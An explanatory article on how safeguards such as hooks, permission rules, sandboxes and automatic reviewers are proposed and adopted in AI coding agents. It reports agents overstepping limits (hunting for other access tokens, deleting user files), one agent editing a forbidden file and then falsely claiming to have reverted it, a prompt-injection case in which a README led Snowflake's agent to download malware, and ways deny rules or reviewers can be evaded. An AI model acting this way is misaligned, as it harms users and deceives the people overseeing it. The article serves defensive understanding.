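# How safety features get proposed and adopted in AI coding agents

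## Coding agents and the safeguards built around them

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and call other services until a programming task is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are well-known examples. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works on the developer's machine with much the same access as the developer, so it can delete months of work, leak passwords or break a running service. Vendors therefore add safeguards, which are product features that limit, check or reverse what an agent does. Some safeguards begin as user requests or as add-ons by outside programmers, others follow an accident, and vendors design many themselves.

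### The agent loop

A coding agent has two parts. The model produces text, and an ordinary program around it, often called the harness, does everything else. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how they work together. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model can respond by requesting a tool call, such as running a command. The harness then carries out the call, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message for the user instead.

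Suppose a developer types "fix the failing tests", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The model requests a run of the test suite, and the harness runs it and returns the error messages. The model then requests a search for the relevant source files, reads them and requests an edit, which the harness writes to disk. The tests pass on a second run. The model writes a short closing message, and the developer can then enter another prompt.

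Nothing changes on the machine until the harness executes a request, so the harness can refuse or ask the user for approval before every step. The loop is also vulnerable because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the model reads next, even if a stranger wrote it. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin notes, which is more than most people will inspect one at a time.

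### What can go wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. The second is an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, as when an agent treats a shared resource as a private test copy. The third is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page, the harness passes them to the model, and the agent starts to work for the attacker. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see misaligned models in practice, though it evaluates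 every model it releases for misalignment.

Overeagerness and honest mistakes can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic classes the deletion of some remote branches (separate lines of work on a shared code server) as overeagerness but attributes it to a misinterpreted instruction, so it could equally be called an honest mistake. The list also omits a threat that Scott Logic, a software consultancy, describes. An intruder at the company hosting the model could add tool calls to the model's replies, and an unprotected harness would run them.

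Anthropic argues that blocking the action is the defence in all four cases. That holds for a deletion, which is equally harmful whatever led to it, but less well for a model that deliberately hides its intent. Such a model could word a request to look harmless, or do its damage where no check applies, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) warn about OpenAI's own automatic reviewer in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

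### Where each safeguard acts

Developers give a coding agent written instructions in a plain-text file in the project, named CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for many other agents. The harness loads the file into the conversation when a session starts, before the agent's first action. Typical lines are "run the tests before committing" or "never push directly to main".

Plan mode, which also comes early, limits the agent to reading and proposing a plan, so the developer can see the plan and decide whether to reject it before any source file changes.

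Once the model has requested an action, the harness can check it against permission rules, which are settings that allow a kind of action, deny it, or make the harness ask the user first. Claude Code tries deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, the first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific. A rule that denies every command beginning with `aws`, the tool for controlling Amazon's cloud, therefore blocks a harmless listing command that a narrower rule allows.

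Hooks cover cases too complicated for a pattern. A hook is the user's own script, which the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as before each edit. An example script in Anthropic's guide to hooks compares the target file with a list of protected names, including `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. If the name matches, the script blocks the edit, and the model receives the reason and can try another way.

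An approval prompt lets the user decide whether the agent runs a command. Before the agent runs tests, for example, Claude Code's manual mode shows the command with a short description and offers several answers, including "yes", "no" and "yes, and don't ask again". The last answer saves a permanent allow rule for that project, so a tired user can remove the same prompt from every later session with one click. Bypass mode turns the prompts off altogether.

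An automatic reviewer is a second AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions instead of the user. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, examines shell commands (text commands to the operating system), web requests and file changes outside the project folder. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the reviewer so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

All these checks end once execution begins. As Scott Logic describes, an agent with permission to run code it has just written can use that code to do what the rules forbid it to do directly. A sandbox addresses this by limiting the files and network addresses that a command can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine sets these limits, and any program that the command starts inherits them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* treats sandboxes and approvals as separate controls that work together. The sandbox sets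 the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, Auto-review, judges only requests to cross that boundary.

A sandbox may cover less than a user expects. Codex does not confine tools that outside servers supply, according to Bolin. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the file-editing tools and hooks, which run directly on the machine. Running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine confines them too, but takes more work to set up.

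Checkpoints let users undo an agent's edits after the fact. Claude Code copies a file before editing it so that the user can roll back to the earlier state. Anthropic says that checkpoints can restore files but cannot undo a change to a remote database or recall a faulty release that has gone live.

An organisation's administrator can use managed settings to define permission rules, turn on the sandbox or forbid bypass mode on every developer's machine. Individual developers cannot weaken these settings.

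### Enforced rules and written instructions

Software enforces permission rules and sandboxes regardless of what the model writes, while a written instruction works only if the model follows it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration" and offers no guarantee of strict compliance. Approval prompts and automatic reviewers fall in between, because the harness reliably enforces the decision but a person or a model has to make it.

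*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) gives the example of "never run npm publish" (the command that releases a JavaScript package to the public) and "never put customer secrets in logs", which look alike because both are ordinary sentences. A deny rule can enforce the first, but the second requires a judgement about what counts as a secret, and no built-in control in Claude Code makes that judgement.

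Yan used a keyword search to find security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files, then checked whether Claude Code already had a control that covered each rule in full. It did for 4.4% of the rules under the strictest standard and for up to about 16% under looser ones. Controls often did not cover a rule because it had conditions. For example, a deny rule can block `npm publish` every time, but it cannot make an exception for release days. The search missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of the files, and some teams may enforce theirs through hooks or other checks that Yan did not count. Still, the low share suggests that developers often write rules in prose because Claude Code offers no firmer way to enforce them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents the same rules file with their approval prompts off. Dhuri found that the file acted as advice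 where the test could measure its effect, but too few runs reached the security boundaries to draw a conclusion about those.

The difference matters because people rely on both kinds of rule at once and seldom say which is which. A later study, *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In five, the person had treated a written instruction as a firm limit. One Gemini CLI user asked the agent to leave recent files alone and to list old ones before deleting anything. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, and the user had no backup. A commenter noted that the request had no punctuation and could be misread. In another 17 episodes, the control worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Yan chose the episodes for their detail, so the counts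 do not show how common these problems are.

Enforced rules can also be narrow. A deny rule against commands that begin with `git push`, which sends code to a shared server, does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic advises against treating such a rule as a security boundary and points to the sandbox for limits that do not depend on the command's wording.

### From proposal to use

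A safeguard can exist for years and protect hardly anyone, so it helps to separate five stages of adoption. Someone *proposes* the safeguard, perhaps in a feature request. The vendor *releases* it, often as an option that users must find and switch on, and may later turn it *on by default*. An organisation may *require* it of its developers. The last stage is developers actually *using* it, which may not happen even after the other four.

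Defaults and requirements are easy to confuse because an administrator can set both. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, users cannot override a requirement, but they can change a managed default during a session, and Codex restores it at the next start. The stages also do not always come in the same order. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, had made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees before Anthropic made it the default for ordinary subscribers in August 2026.

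Users can turn off or weaken a safety feature after it is released, and many did so with Claude Code's approval prompts. For a long time, Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files. Yet 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Many of those rules allowed any command that starts Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

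Users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear. This alone does not prove carelessness because, as Anthropic concedes, most prompts probably concern harmless commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they do push back when the question seems worth reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, also cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

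Anthropic published its numbers in an announcement that argued for replacing the prompts, so it had a reason to make the prompts look bad. The 25% also combines sessions on unprotected laptops with sessions inside containers, where Anthropic recommends bypass mode. The general pattern is probably real, though, because a competitor saw it too. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`, and that one user's settings always allowed Codex to launch a copy of itself with the safeguards off.

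### What the public record holds

Most outside knowledge of these stages comes from four kinds of public record. An issue tracker, the public list where users report faults and request features, records what people asked for, when they asked and how the maintainers replied, often with logs attached. Codex's tracker also contains some of the reasoning behind the design, which Bolin invites readers to look up there. Issue trackers omit unreported incidents, and Yan adds that reading a fix in the source code cannot show that it reached users. A changelog, the vendor's dated list of what each release changed, is good evidence of when a safeguard appeared but poor evidence of why. Version notes in the documentation have the same limit. Anthropic's notes record that before version 2.1.235 of Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file prompt approved the action for the rest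 of the session. They don't record who noticed this or whether it did any damage. Security advisories, the notices that vendors issue about flaws, typically identify the affected versions and the fixed one, but they omit flaws that the vendor fixed without a notice. Incident accounts give one party's version of the order of events, and the fullest ones may stay private. Anthropic has published a handful of adapted examples from its internal incident log.

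These records don't include sales calls where a large customer makes a purchase conditional on some control, or meetings where vendors prioritize features. A popular request may therefore have had no influence on the release that followed it, and engineers may already be working on a request that has gone unanswered for a year.

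## How user requests move through public issue trackers

Most public proposals for a new safeguard begin as an issue, a numbered page with a title, a description and a comment thread. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI have their issue trackers on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue. Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, post requests on the company's forum, where others can like them and reply.

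### From filing to closure

Maintainers, the people who run a project, sort new issues by attaching labels. Codex's feature requests carry the label "enhancement", which separates them from bug reports. If an issue repeats an earlier request, a maintainer usually closes it as a duplicate and links to the original. This keeps the discussion in one place, but votes on the closed issue don't transfer to the original, so an idea that ten people file separately can look less popular than it is.

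Other users vote by adding a thumbs-up to the opening post. In the comments, they describe how they would use the feature and how they manage without it.

A maintainer can close an issue as "completed" once the feature is out, or as "not planned", which is GitHub's term for a refusal. Some projects also run a bot that closes issues after a long period without activity. The bot may also mark them "not planned", so that status alone does not prove that anyone considered the request. Many requests stay open.

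OpenAI ranks feature requests for Codex by upvotes and closes those that get too few, according to its stated rule, which a user quoted on the OpenAI developer forum in *Codex features are prioritized by votes in GitHub issues tab* (2026). The rule gives no threshold or deadline. OpenAI also asks people to describe their problem instead of a solution, because several solutions may exist. A requester may therefore get something quite different from what they had in mind, which makes it harder to match requests to releases.

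The same post lists the ten open requests with the most votes on 16 February 2026. Hooks came first with 398 votes, and a way to exclude sensitive files came third with 178. A request to review and approve changes inside the code editor had 87, fewer than a request for control over the colour theme (95) and slightly more than one for a sound when Codex finishes a task (82). Ranking by votes probably favours convenience over protection against rare but serious harm, because users see the colours every day but few have had an agent leak a password.

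Maintainers can also refuse a request without waiting for votes. In a November 2025 Hacker News post, *Codex can read sensitive files outside the CWD without approval*, the user thomas34298 complained that Codex's sandbox did not stop the agent from reading files outside the project, such as the private keys developers use to log in to servers. According to thomas34298, Codex's developers closed issues about the problem and suggested running Codex in a container or virtual machine. That would work, but users would have to set it up themselves.

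Some requests never reach the right people. In *Feature Request*, JamesR404v2 addressed the "Codex CLI team" and asked for lists of commands that Codex would always allow or always stop, but filed it in a Microsoft repository, where it had no label and no assignee.

### Open and closed source code

Codex and Gemini CLI are open source, so anyone may read, change and run their code. Claude Code and Cursor are not, although Anthropic keeps Claude Code's tracker and changelog on GitHub. GitHub has published the code for the VS Code editor's chat extension for its own coding assistant, Copilot, but not the code for the service behind it.

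If a request isn't adopted, a Codex user can add the missing check to a private copy of the program, known as a fork, but then has to keep the copy up to date. Claude Code users lack that option. When Anthropic released hooks, one Hacker News commenter welcomed them but wished Anthropic would "just let me fork the damn thing already", according to a copy of the discussion on the reader site frontpage.

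A vendor that publishes its code can still refuse changes from outsiders. In Codex's repository, a bot checks that each contributor has signed a licence agreement, and a label marks changes that OpenAI employees wrote, including the first hooks code. Outsiders can follow the review of these changes, and the hooks review included an argument about safety.

### How hooks spread

A user who posts as ramoz proposed hooks for Claude Code in issue 712, before the end of June 2025. The user later explained that the purpose was to build "an integrated governance capability", meaning software that holds an agent to an organisation's policies. The original proposal also included automating linting, in which a program checks code for style and simple mistakes.

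Anthropic released hooks for Claude Code on 30 June 2025, according to *Claude Code Hooks* (Anna, 2025), a post on the blog of the AI service CometAPI. In the Hacker News discussion that followed, *Claude Code now supports Hooks* (2025), the user ramoz thanked Anthropic for having "supported the idea of this feature from a github issue submission".

Commenters there wanted hooks largely because Claude Code had not reliably followed written instructions. One wrote that it sometimes missed rules in CLAUDE.md, and ramoz replied, "In many cases." Another gave the example of a hook that could let the agent run a web project's tests but block a similar command that generates changes to the database's structure. The hook's script blocks a command by returning 2 as its exit code, the number a program uses to report its result.

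A third commenter objected that permission rules could already do this. A fourth, in the longer copy on frontpage, replied that those rules only matched simple text patterns. Both were partly right, because a rule can distinguish between two fixed commands but cannot handle conditions.

ramoz also made a more general argument for hooks in that discussion. Model vendors "cannot be responsible for ultimate alignment with their users", ramoz wrote, so the best they can do for now is to give users and businesses a place to enforce their own requirements.

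The idea had precedents. Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, has long run users' scripts before it records a change, and one commenter linked to documentation showing that Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, already had hooks. But Claude Code's version became the one that users of other tools cited.

Anthropic kept extending the hooks feature through the summer. Within three days of the release, users could set a time limit for each hook command. From 23 July, a hook could make Claude Code ask the user about an action, instead of only allowing or refusing it. On 4 August, Anthropic added a setting that turns all hooks off. In November, it added a hook that runs when Claude Code is about to show an approval prompt and can answer the prompt using the user's own logic.

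One Cursor user in the Hacker News discussion wanted the same feature and had so far relied on written rules that "sort of work some of the time". On Cursor's forum, a user started a thread called *Request* to ask for something like Claude Code's hooks, and pasted in a Claude Code configuration as an example. The user was building a tool to help companies track which code an AI had written, and could not find a way to trigger it from Cursor. The opening post drew 11 likes. Others in the thread wanted to run tests automatically or connect a memory tool, but nobody mentioned stopping a dangerous command.

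Cursor then released a beta version of hooks in version 1.7, which AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.7 adds prompt autocomplete, agent Hooks, team rules, shareable deeplinks* (2025) covered in October. The release notes, Cursor's *Agent Autocomplete, Hooks, and Team Rules*, suggest using hooks to audit the agent, block commands or remove secrets from what the model reads. People in the forum thread had hardly asked for these control features. Cursor may have had other customers in mind, or it may have adopted uses that Claude Code's hooks had already made familiar.

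Codex users waited longer, despite the 398 votes. On 2 March 2026, an OpenAI employee opened the pull request *start of hooks engine* (eternal-openai, 2026). A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it joins the product. OpenAI merged this one on 10 March, just over eight months after Anthropic's release.

The change let a user's script run when a session starts and when the agent is about to stop. It could not run a script before each command, so it could not yet block a dangerous one. *Codex CLI Hooks Deep Dive* (Vaughan, 2026) lists one more hook in the first experimental release, which could inspect or block what the user typed. Users had to turn the feature on themselves. By late May, *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (Vaughan, 2026) described a finished feature with ten kinds of hook, including one that runs before a shell command. OpenAI now enables hooks by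 default, and administrators can force them off.

Users wanted hooks as a safeguard, but a reviewer of the March change pointed out that they run outside Codex's sandbox. The stop hook also receives the model's latest message as input, so a carelessly written script could execute something the model wrote. The reviewer called this "a bit dangerous". eternal-openai agreed that hooks are inherently unsafe but did not think it was OpenAI's job to secure them, which left the risk with whoever writes the script.

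On 11 March 2026, the day after OpenAI's merge, GitHub (2026) released hooks as a public preview in Copilot for JetBrains code editors and listed enforcing policies as one use. Gemini CLI also has hooks, but *Hooking Coding Agents with the Cedar Policy Language* notes that every coding agent implements them differently. Gemini CLI's hooks, for example, can act before and after the model produces text. A company that uses several agents therefore has to adapt its checks to each one.

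### Other safety requests

The table below lists the three requests for hooks and seven others. All ten left some record of their support or outcome, and most concern Codex because a user published vote counts for its requests. Requests that nobody noticed are harder to find, so the table doesn't give a success rate. Where the exact filing date is unknown, the table gives limits on the date based on other events.

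| Request | Tool | Filed | Support | Outcome | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Claude Code | Before 30 June 2025 | No count | Released | 30 June 2025 |
| Hooks | Cursor | Between July and October 2025 | 11 likes | Released as beta | By October 2025 |
| Hooks | Codex | Before 16 February 2026 | 398 votes | Released as experiment, later finished | March 2026 |
| Plan mode | Codex | Before 16 February 2026 | 407 votes | Completed | By 16 February 2026 |
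| Exclude sensitive files | Codex | Before 16 February 2026 | 178 votes | Still open on that date, later met in part | Rules against reading files, by April 2026 |
| Stop reads outside the project | Codex | By November 2025 | No count | Closed, with advice to use a container | See previous row |
| Let a script answer approval prompts | Codex | After 2 March 2026 | No count | Released as a hook | 2026 |
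| Approve changes in the code editor | Codex | Before 16 February 2026 | 87 votes | Still open on that date | None known |
| Allow and deny lists for commands | Codex, but filed with Microsoft | Undated | None | Unanswered | None in reply |
| Keep the agent out of `.env` files | Cursor | After version 2.5 | No count | Default unchanged, user referred to a setting | Setting already existed |

Plan mode had the most votes of any Codex request in the table. Claude Code had offered it since at least June 2025, when Anthropic's changelog listed improvements to it. Plan mode is a safeguard, but it appealed to users mainly because it improved results, and people who wanted those results helped get it adopted. In the hooks discussion on frontpage, one developer cited Claude Code's plan mode as a reason for leaving Cursor, because the agent carried out complex tasks more reliably with it.

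A release may meet only part of a request, as happened with the request to exclude sensitive files. *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Codex could enforce rules against reading chosen files, and administrators could impose those rules on developers. This covers much of what people wanted, including part of the earlier complaint about files outside the project. But users have to know which files to name, and thomas34298 had objected that Codex read files outside the project without asking.

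JamesR404v2 asked for allow and deny lists to address approval fatigue. Approving dozens of harmless commands, such as one that lists files, was tedious, but the alternative was to allow everything and lose any check on commands that delete files or discard work. JamesR404v2 wanted some commands to trigger a prompt even in the "allow everything" setting. On 11 August 2025, Anthropic added a similar control to Claude Code, a permission rule that makes the tool always ask before certain actions.

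Cursor dropped half of that idea in version 1.3, which replaced deny lists with allow lists for commands that run automatically, as Venom reported in *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*. A deny list misses commands worded in an unexpected way, while an allow list is safer because an unfamiliar command triggers a prompt. Users can be right about the problem and still ask for a weak solution, which is a good reason for OpenAI to want problem statements.

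Cursor also removed a protection that one user had expected. In *Dot env files are being read by the agent*, a customer reported that the agent was reading the secrets in `.env` files. According to the reply, Cursor used to ignore these files by default but intentionally stopped in version 2.5, and users could choose to exclude them. The complaint led to this workaround but did not restore the old default.

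### The failures people report

Issue trackers also hold thousands of complaints about what agents did. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 GitHub issues from the repositories of 13 AI coding systems, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues were relevant, which left 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547 safety failures, which Hasan and Biswas define as unintended harm during ordinary use, with no attacker involved.

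The reviewers rated each failure from 1 to 5 according to how much damage it did and how hard it was to repair. They rated 326, or nearly 60%, as high or critical. A critical failure was immediate and irreversible, such as the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code. A high one was recoverable, but only with a lot of manual work. By the study's count, 170 of the failures involved lost data and 101 involved a security breach.

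In one case a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. Claude Code chose a database costing $375 a month without warning. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. In another case a user told the agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely claimed to have undone the change. A hook that refused edits to existing files would have stopped that edit. Preventing the database charge is harder, because a check would depend on how much the user was willing to pay.

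Over 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration. These tasks may fail more often because they require the agent to change things, but they may also be what people most often use agents for. We can't tell which kind of task is riskiest without knowing how many of each kind went well.

The counts have other limits. People are more likely to report serious failures than minor ones, which probably raises the share of severe cases. Hasan and Biswas removed duplicates, so a failure that affected a hundred users could count once. They also excluded six agent frameworks because those frameworks' trackers mostly covered faults in the surrounding tool, not the model. Approval prompts and sandboxes are part of that tool, so the study may miss some cases where a safeguard failed.

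The reviewers excluded feature requests, even those that users framed as safety concerns. The study is therefore evidence that people need better safeguards, but it cannot show how vendors respond to requests for them.

### Does user demand drive releases?

Vendors may have added hooks for reasons other than user requests, even where the requests came first. A vendor may already have been working on the feature or may have copied it from a competitor, or users and vendors may have been reacting separately to the same failures.

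OpenAI's voting rule is the best general reason to think that user demand matters, at least for Codex. Plan mode and hooks had far more votes than the request to exclude sensitive files, and both arrived by March 2026. But eternal-openai did not mention a user request when describing the first hooks code, and justified several choices during the review by citing an unnamed "existing spec". The spec was probably Anthropic's design, since the names of the first hooks and the use of exit code 2 match Claude Code's. The votes could still have had an influence, because many Codex users may have voted for hooks after seeing them in Claude Code.

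A later Codex change, which added hooks for permission requests, is linked more directly to user requests. Its developer wrote that it "also addresses" two user issues, according to *Commit Graph*, a log of changes to Codex's code. One was a request for a script that could approve or deny actions automatically, and the other was a request to play a sound when Codex was waiting for an answer. OpenAI clearly knew about both requests, but "also" means there may have been another reason for the change. The only reason the developer gave was "We need `PermissionRequest` hook support!"

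For Claude Code, the credit given to issue 712 comes from ramoz, who filed it and knows what it requested but could not see how Anthropic decided. The clearest case of Anthropic responding to users involves output styles, a non-safety feature that changes how Claude Code writes its answers. Anthropic announced on 30 October 2025 that it would phase out the feature, then reversed the decision five days later "based on community feedback". Users can evidently get a quick response when they are about to lose a feature they already have. Those who request a new safeguard have less evidence of its value to offer, and the vendor has to build it first.

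Cursor released hooks within about three months of Anthropic, after a forum thread whose opening post had 11 likes, while Codex took more than eight months with hundreds of votes. If votes alone had decided the order, Codex would have had hooks first. Likes and votes on different sites are not directly comparable, and Cursor may have heard from customers privately. Still, the order fits competition between vendors at least as well as it fits public demand.

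User requests probably affect when a vendor builds a feature more than whether anyone thinks of it. Better evidence of their influence would be a maintainer's note that votes had moved a feature ahead of other work, or a plan that changed after users objected. Even a vendor that listens closely has to choose between requests. Hooks let users build some of the missing safeguards themselves.

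## How open-source add-ons supply missing safeguards

Outside programmers can add safeguards to a coding agent without waiting for the vendor. They can write hooks, which receive the details of each action before it happens, or plugins, which can contain ready-made hooks. They can also run the agent or its commands in a separate sandbox. Hooks can apply rules based on what an action means, such as allowing a push to a test branch but not to the main one. A sandbox can't make such distinctions, but its limits apply however the agent words a command.

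### A hook that protects a file

Suppose Claude Code is connecting a website to a payment service and tries to edit `.env` to store the new password. The user has installed the file-protection script from Anthropic's guide to hooks and set it to run before every use of the Edit and Write tools. Claude Code pauses the edit, starts the script and passes it a structured description of the request, including the tool's name and the file's path.

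The script compares the path with a list of protected patterns, which includes `.env`, `.git` (the folder where Git keeps a project's history) and `package-lock.json` (which records the exact version of each outside package). Because `.env` is on the list, the script prints a message that starts with "Blocked:" and exits with code 2. Claude Code cancels the edit and passes the message to the model, which can then prompt the user to add the password by hand.

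If the path is not on the list, the script exits with code 0, and Claude Code still runs its usual permission checks. A refusal holds even in bypass mode, because the hook runs before Claude Code checks the permission mode.

The script runs only for the two editing tools, so the agent can still read the password with another tool or change the file with a shell command. Anthropic suggests also running the script for shell commands and having it list changed files with `git status`. That usually misses changes to `.env`, because developers usually tell Git to ignore that file and `git status` omits ignored files. Another kind of hook can watch a named file, but it runs only after the file has changed.

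If a hook's script crashes, Claude Code normally shows an error notice and lets the action through. Users can set a hook to block the action when the hook fails, but they have to know about the setting. A project's settings file can also turn off all of a user's hooks, so a developer who opens someone else's project could lose the protection without noticing. Hooks in an organisation's managed settings keep running even then.

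Some programmers publish ready-made hooks. One free pack, cc-safe-setup, installs with a single command and blocks destructive actions. Its makers promote it in a troubleshooting guide, *Claude Code ignores my permission rules and prompts anyway*, which argues that a rule that silently fails is worse than no rule. On Windows, for example, a rule for `C:\Users\alice\project` never applies, because Claude Code converts the path to `/c/Users/alice/project` before comparing it. Hooks can also fail silently. If a hook puts its refusal in the wrong part of its output, Claude Code ignores the refusal and reports no error. The guide advises triggering the action once to see what happens, and this advice applies to the pack's hooks as well.

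### What security plugins offer

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) covers 26 security plugins and tools as of April 2026, alongside research papers and finished products. Of the 26, eight let people write rules for the agent, six let them limit which tools or resources it can use, and four ask for approval before certain actions. Some appear in more than one group. For example, mcp-guardian limits what an agent can call and asks the user to approve calls.

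Counting each tool once, the three groups contain 13 tools, half of the sample. Some of the others may only give advice. For instance, mcp-scan produces a risk report that users can read before they install a tool server, but it doesn't block any of the agent's later actions.

The eight rule-writing tools also differ in how firmly they enforce their rules. Four use a separate program that applies the rules without consulting a model, and three use hooks or similar checks. The last, cursor-security-rules, supplies only written instructions, much like a CLAUDE.md file.

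None of the 26 add-ons tracks which data comes from a trusted source or checks each action against the user's original request, though researchers have proposed both. Wang and colleagues suggest these safeguards are missing because users don't naturally think about trust in terms of data sources and because a check nobody sees is hard to market, but they haven't tested either explanation. Tracking trust would also be hard to add through hooks, since it requires following data through the whole session and a typical hook examines only one action at a time.

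The sample covers tools that their makers market for agent security, including some general kits for building AI applications. It shows which tools were available but doesn't measure how many developers installed each one.

### Sandboxes around the whole agent

Claude Code and Codex have built-in sandboxes, but these can clash with a developer's setup. *Custom coding agent sandboxing with nono* describes a developer who stored the Go programming language's build cache (saved results that speed up later builds) in an unusual folder, which caused trouble with the built-in sandboxes. Another agent, OpenCode, had no sandbox. The developer turned off the built-in sandboxes and used an open-source tool called nono for all the agents. One set of rules is easier to maintain, but a mistake in it affects every agent.

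In November 2026, *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compared nono with Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell for the security company Kudelski Security. The four tools differ mainly in how much of the operating system the agent shares with the developer.

nono starts the agent as an ordinary program and has the kernel, the core of the operating system, restrict it. There is no virtual machine to set up. The restrictions last until the program ends, according to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026). Windows users need Microsoft's Linux subsystem, because nono doesn't yet work on Windows directly. A newer feature gives each tool call its own narrower permissions, so that a tool doesn't automatically get everything the agent can reach.

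OpenShell, from the chip company NVIDIA, also uses kernel restrictions but manages the sandbox through Docker, a program for running containers. NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026) recommends OpenShell and advertises a two-command setup. The tool blocks all outgoing connections unless a policy file allows them. *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026) adds that users can change the network rules while the agent works, but not the file rules, which OpenShell fixes when it creates the sandbox. A developer who forgot to include a folder would have to create a new sandbox.

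Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox run the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel can break out of the container. Pillar Security, a security vendor, rates microVMs the strongest of the common designs but warns that they are more complicated to run.

How complicated a Docker sandbox is to set up depends on the agent. Docker supports Claude Code, Gemini, Codex and Amazon's Kiro, among others. *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) describes setting up a sandbox for Command Code, an agent Docker didn't support. Bisi had to write a description file and a build recipe, install the agent, and arrange for a program outside the sandbox to supply its access key. Anyone who does this also has to keep the agent in the sandbox up to date.

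Microsandbox runs on macOS, Linux and Windows and has libraries for five programming languages, so companies can build it into their own services. According to the project's website, the AI company MiniMax uses it as a backend for agent sessions, and Athena Intelligence runs it on rented servers. Neither example shows that developers use it to protect their own laptops. GitHub stars and download counts wouldn't show that either, because a star is only a bookmark and automated systems may download the same package many times.

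### Sandboxes for commands only

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the agent runs on the developer's computer as usual but sends its commands to a separate sandbox. The programmer Simon Willison developed it with the AI research lab Prime Radiant. He prefers it to putting the agent inside the sandbox because an agent outside can't modify itself or its immediate environment, and the boundary is easier to inspect.

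Willison released three prototypes in November 2026. One emulates a PC inside Node.js, which runs JavaScript. Another uses Apple's container software, and the third combines Microsoft's Quicksand with the QEMU emulator. All three accept requests in the same format, so a developer can switch between them without changing agents.

The simplest demonstration takes two commands. The first starts the sandbox, a small Linux system running on an emulated PC, and gives it access to the project folder. The second starts Pi, an open-source agent, with an extension that sends commands to the sandbox. It also turns off Pi's built-in tools, because otherwise Pi could still run commands directly on the computer. Claude Code and Codex need more setup. The emulated PC is 32-bit, so it can't run programs that exist only in 64-bit versions.

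The user chooses which folders the sandbox can reach and whether it can change them. The sandbox has no network access by default, but the user can allow particular addresses. Willison wanted to make it safer to try cheaper models and models that run on a developer's own computer, which make more mistakes and are easier to trick with prompt injection. He writes that the automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex appear to work well, but that they are built into those products and depend on a model's judgement.

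Willison (2026) had already explained on a personal blog in March why lists of safe commands are not enough. Snowflake's Cortex agent could run `cat`, which normally displays a file, without approval. An attacker could hide instructions in a project's README that made the agent run a longer command that began with `cat` and then downloaded and ran a malicious program. Snowflake has fixed the flaw. A sandbox without network access would have stopped the download.

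Strict limits also get in the way of ordinary work. O'Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, points out that many projects need a local database or an internal service to run their tests. If the sandbox blocks these, the tests fail, and developers may keep adding exceptions until little isolation remains. Even with the sandbox, the agent can damage files in the project folder, and if it writes a harmful script that the developer later runs outside the sandbox, the script has the developer's full access.

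### Keeping passwords out of the sandbox

An agent often needs an access key to use an online service, but an agent that holds the key can leak it. Several sandboxes therefore keep the real key outside. One is Deno Sandbox, a commercial service for running untrusted code, which Willison described in a February 2026 note. Programs inside the sandbox receive only a placeholder. When they send a request to an approved address, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key.

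Willison then learned that the hosting company Fly had a project that did the same, and wrote that he would add the method to his "list of tricks". Nine months later, the three prototypes included a similar feature. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox also keep real keys away from the agent. The idea spread easily because it works without the agent vendor's cooperation.

The method prevents the theft of keys but not their misuse. If a key allows its holder to delete a database, an agent can still send the deletion request through the proxy. To prevent that, developers need to give the key narrower permissions.

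### Testing the boundaries

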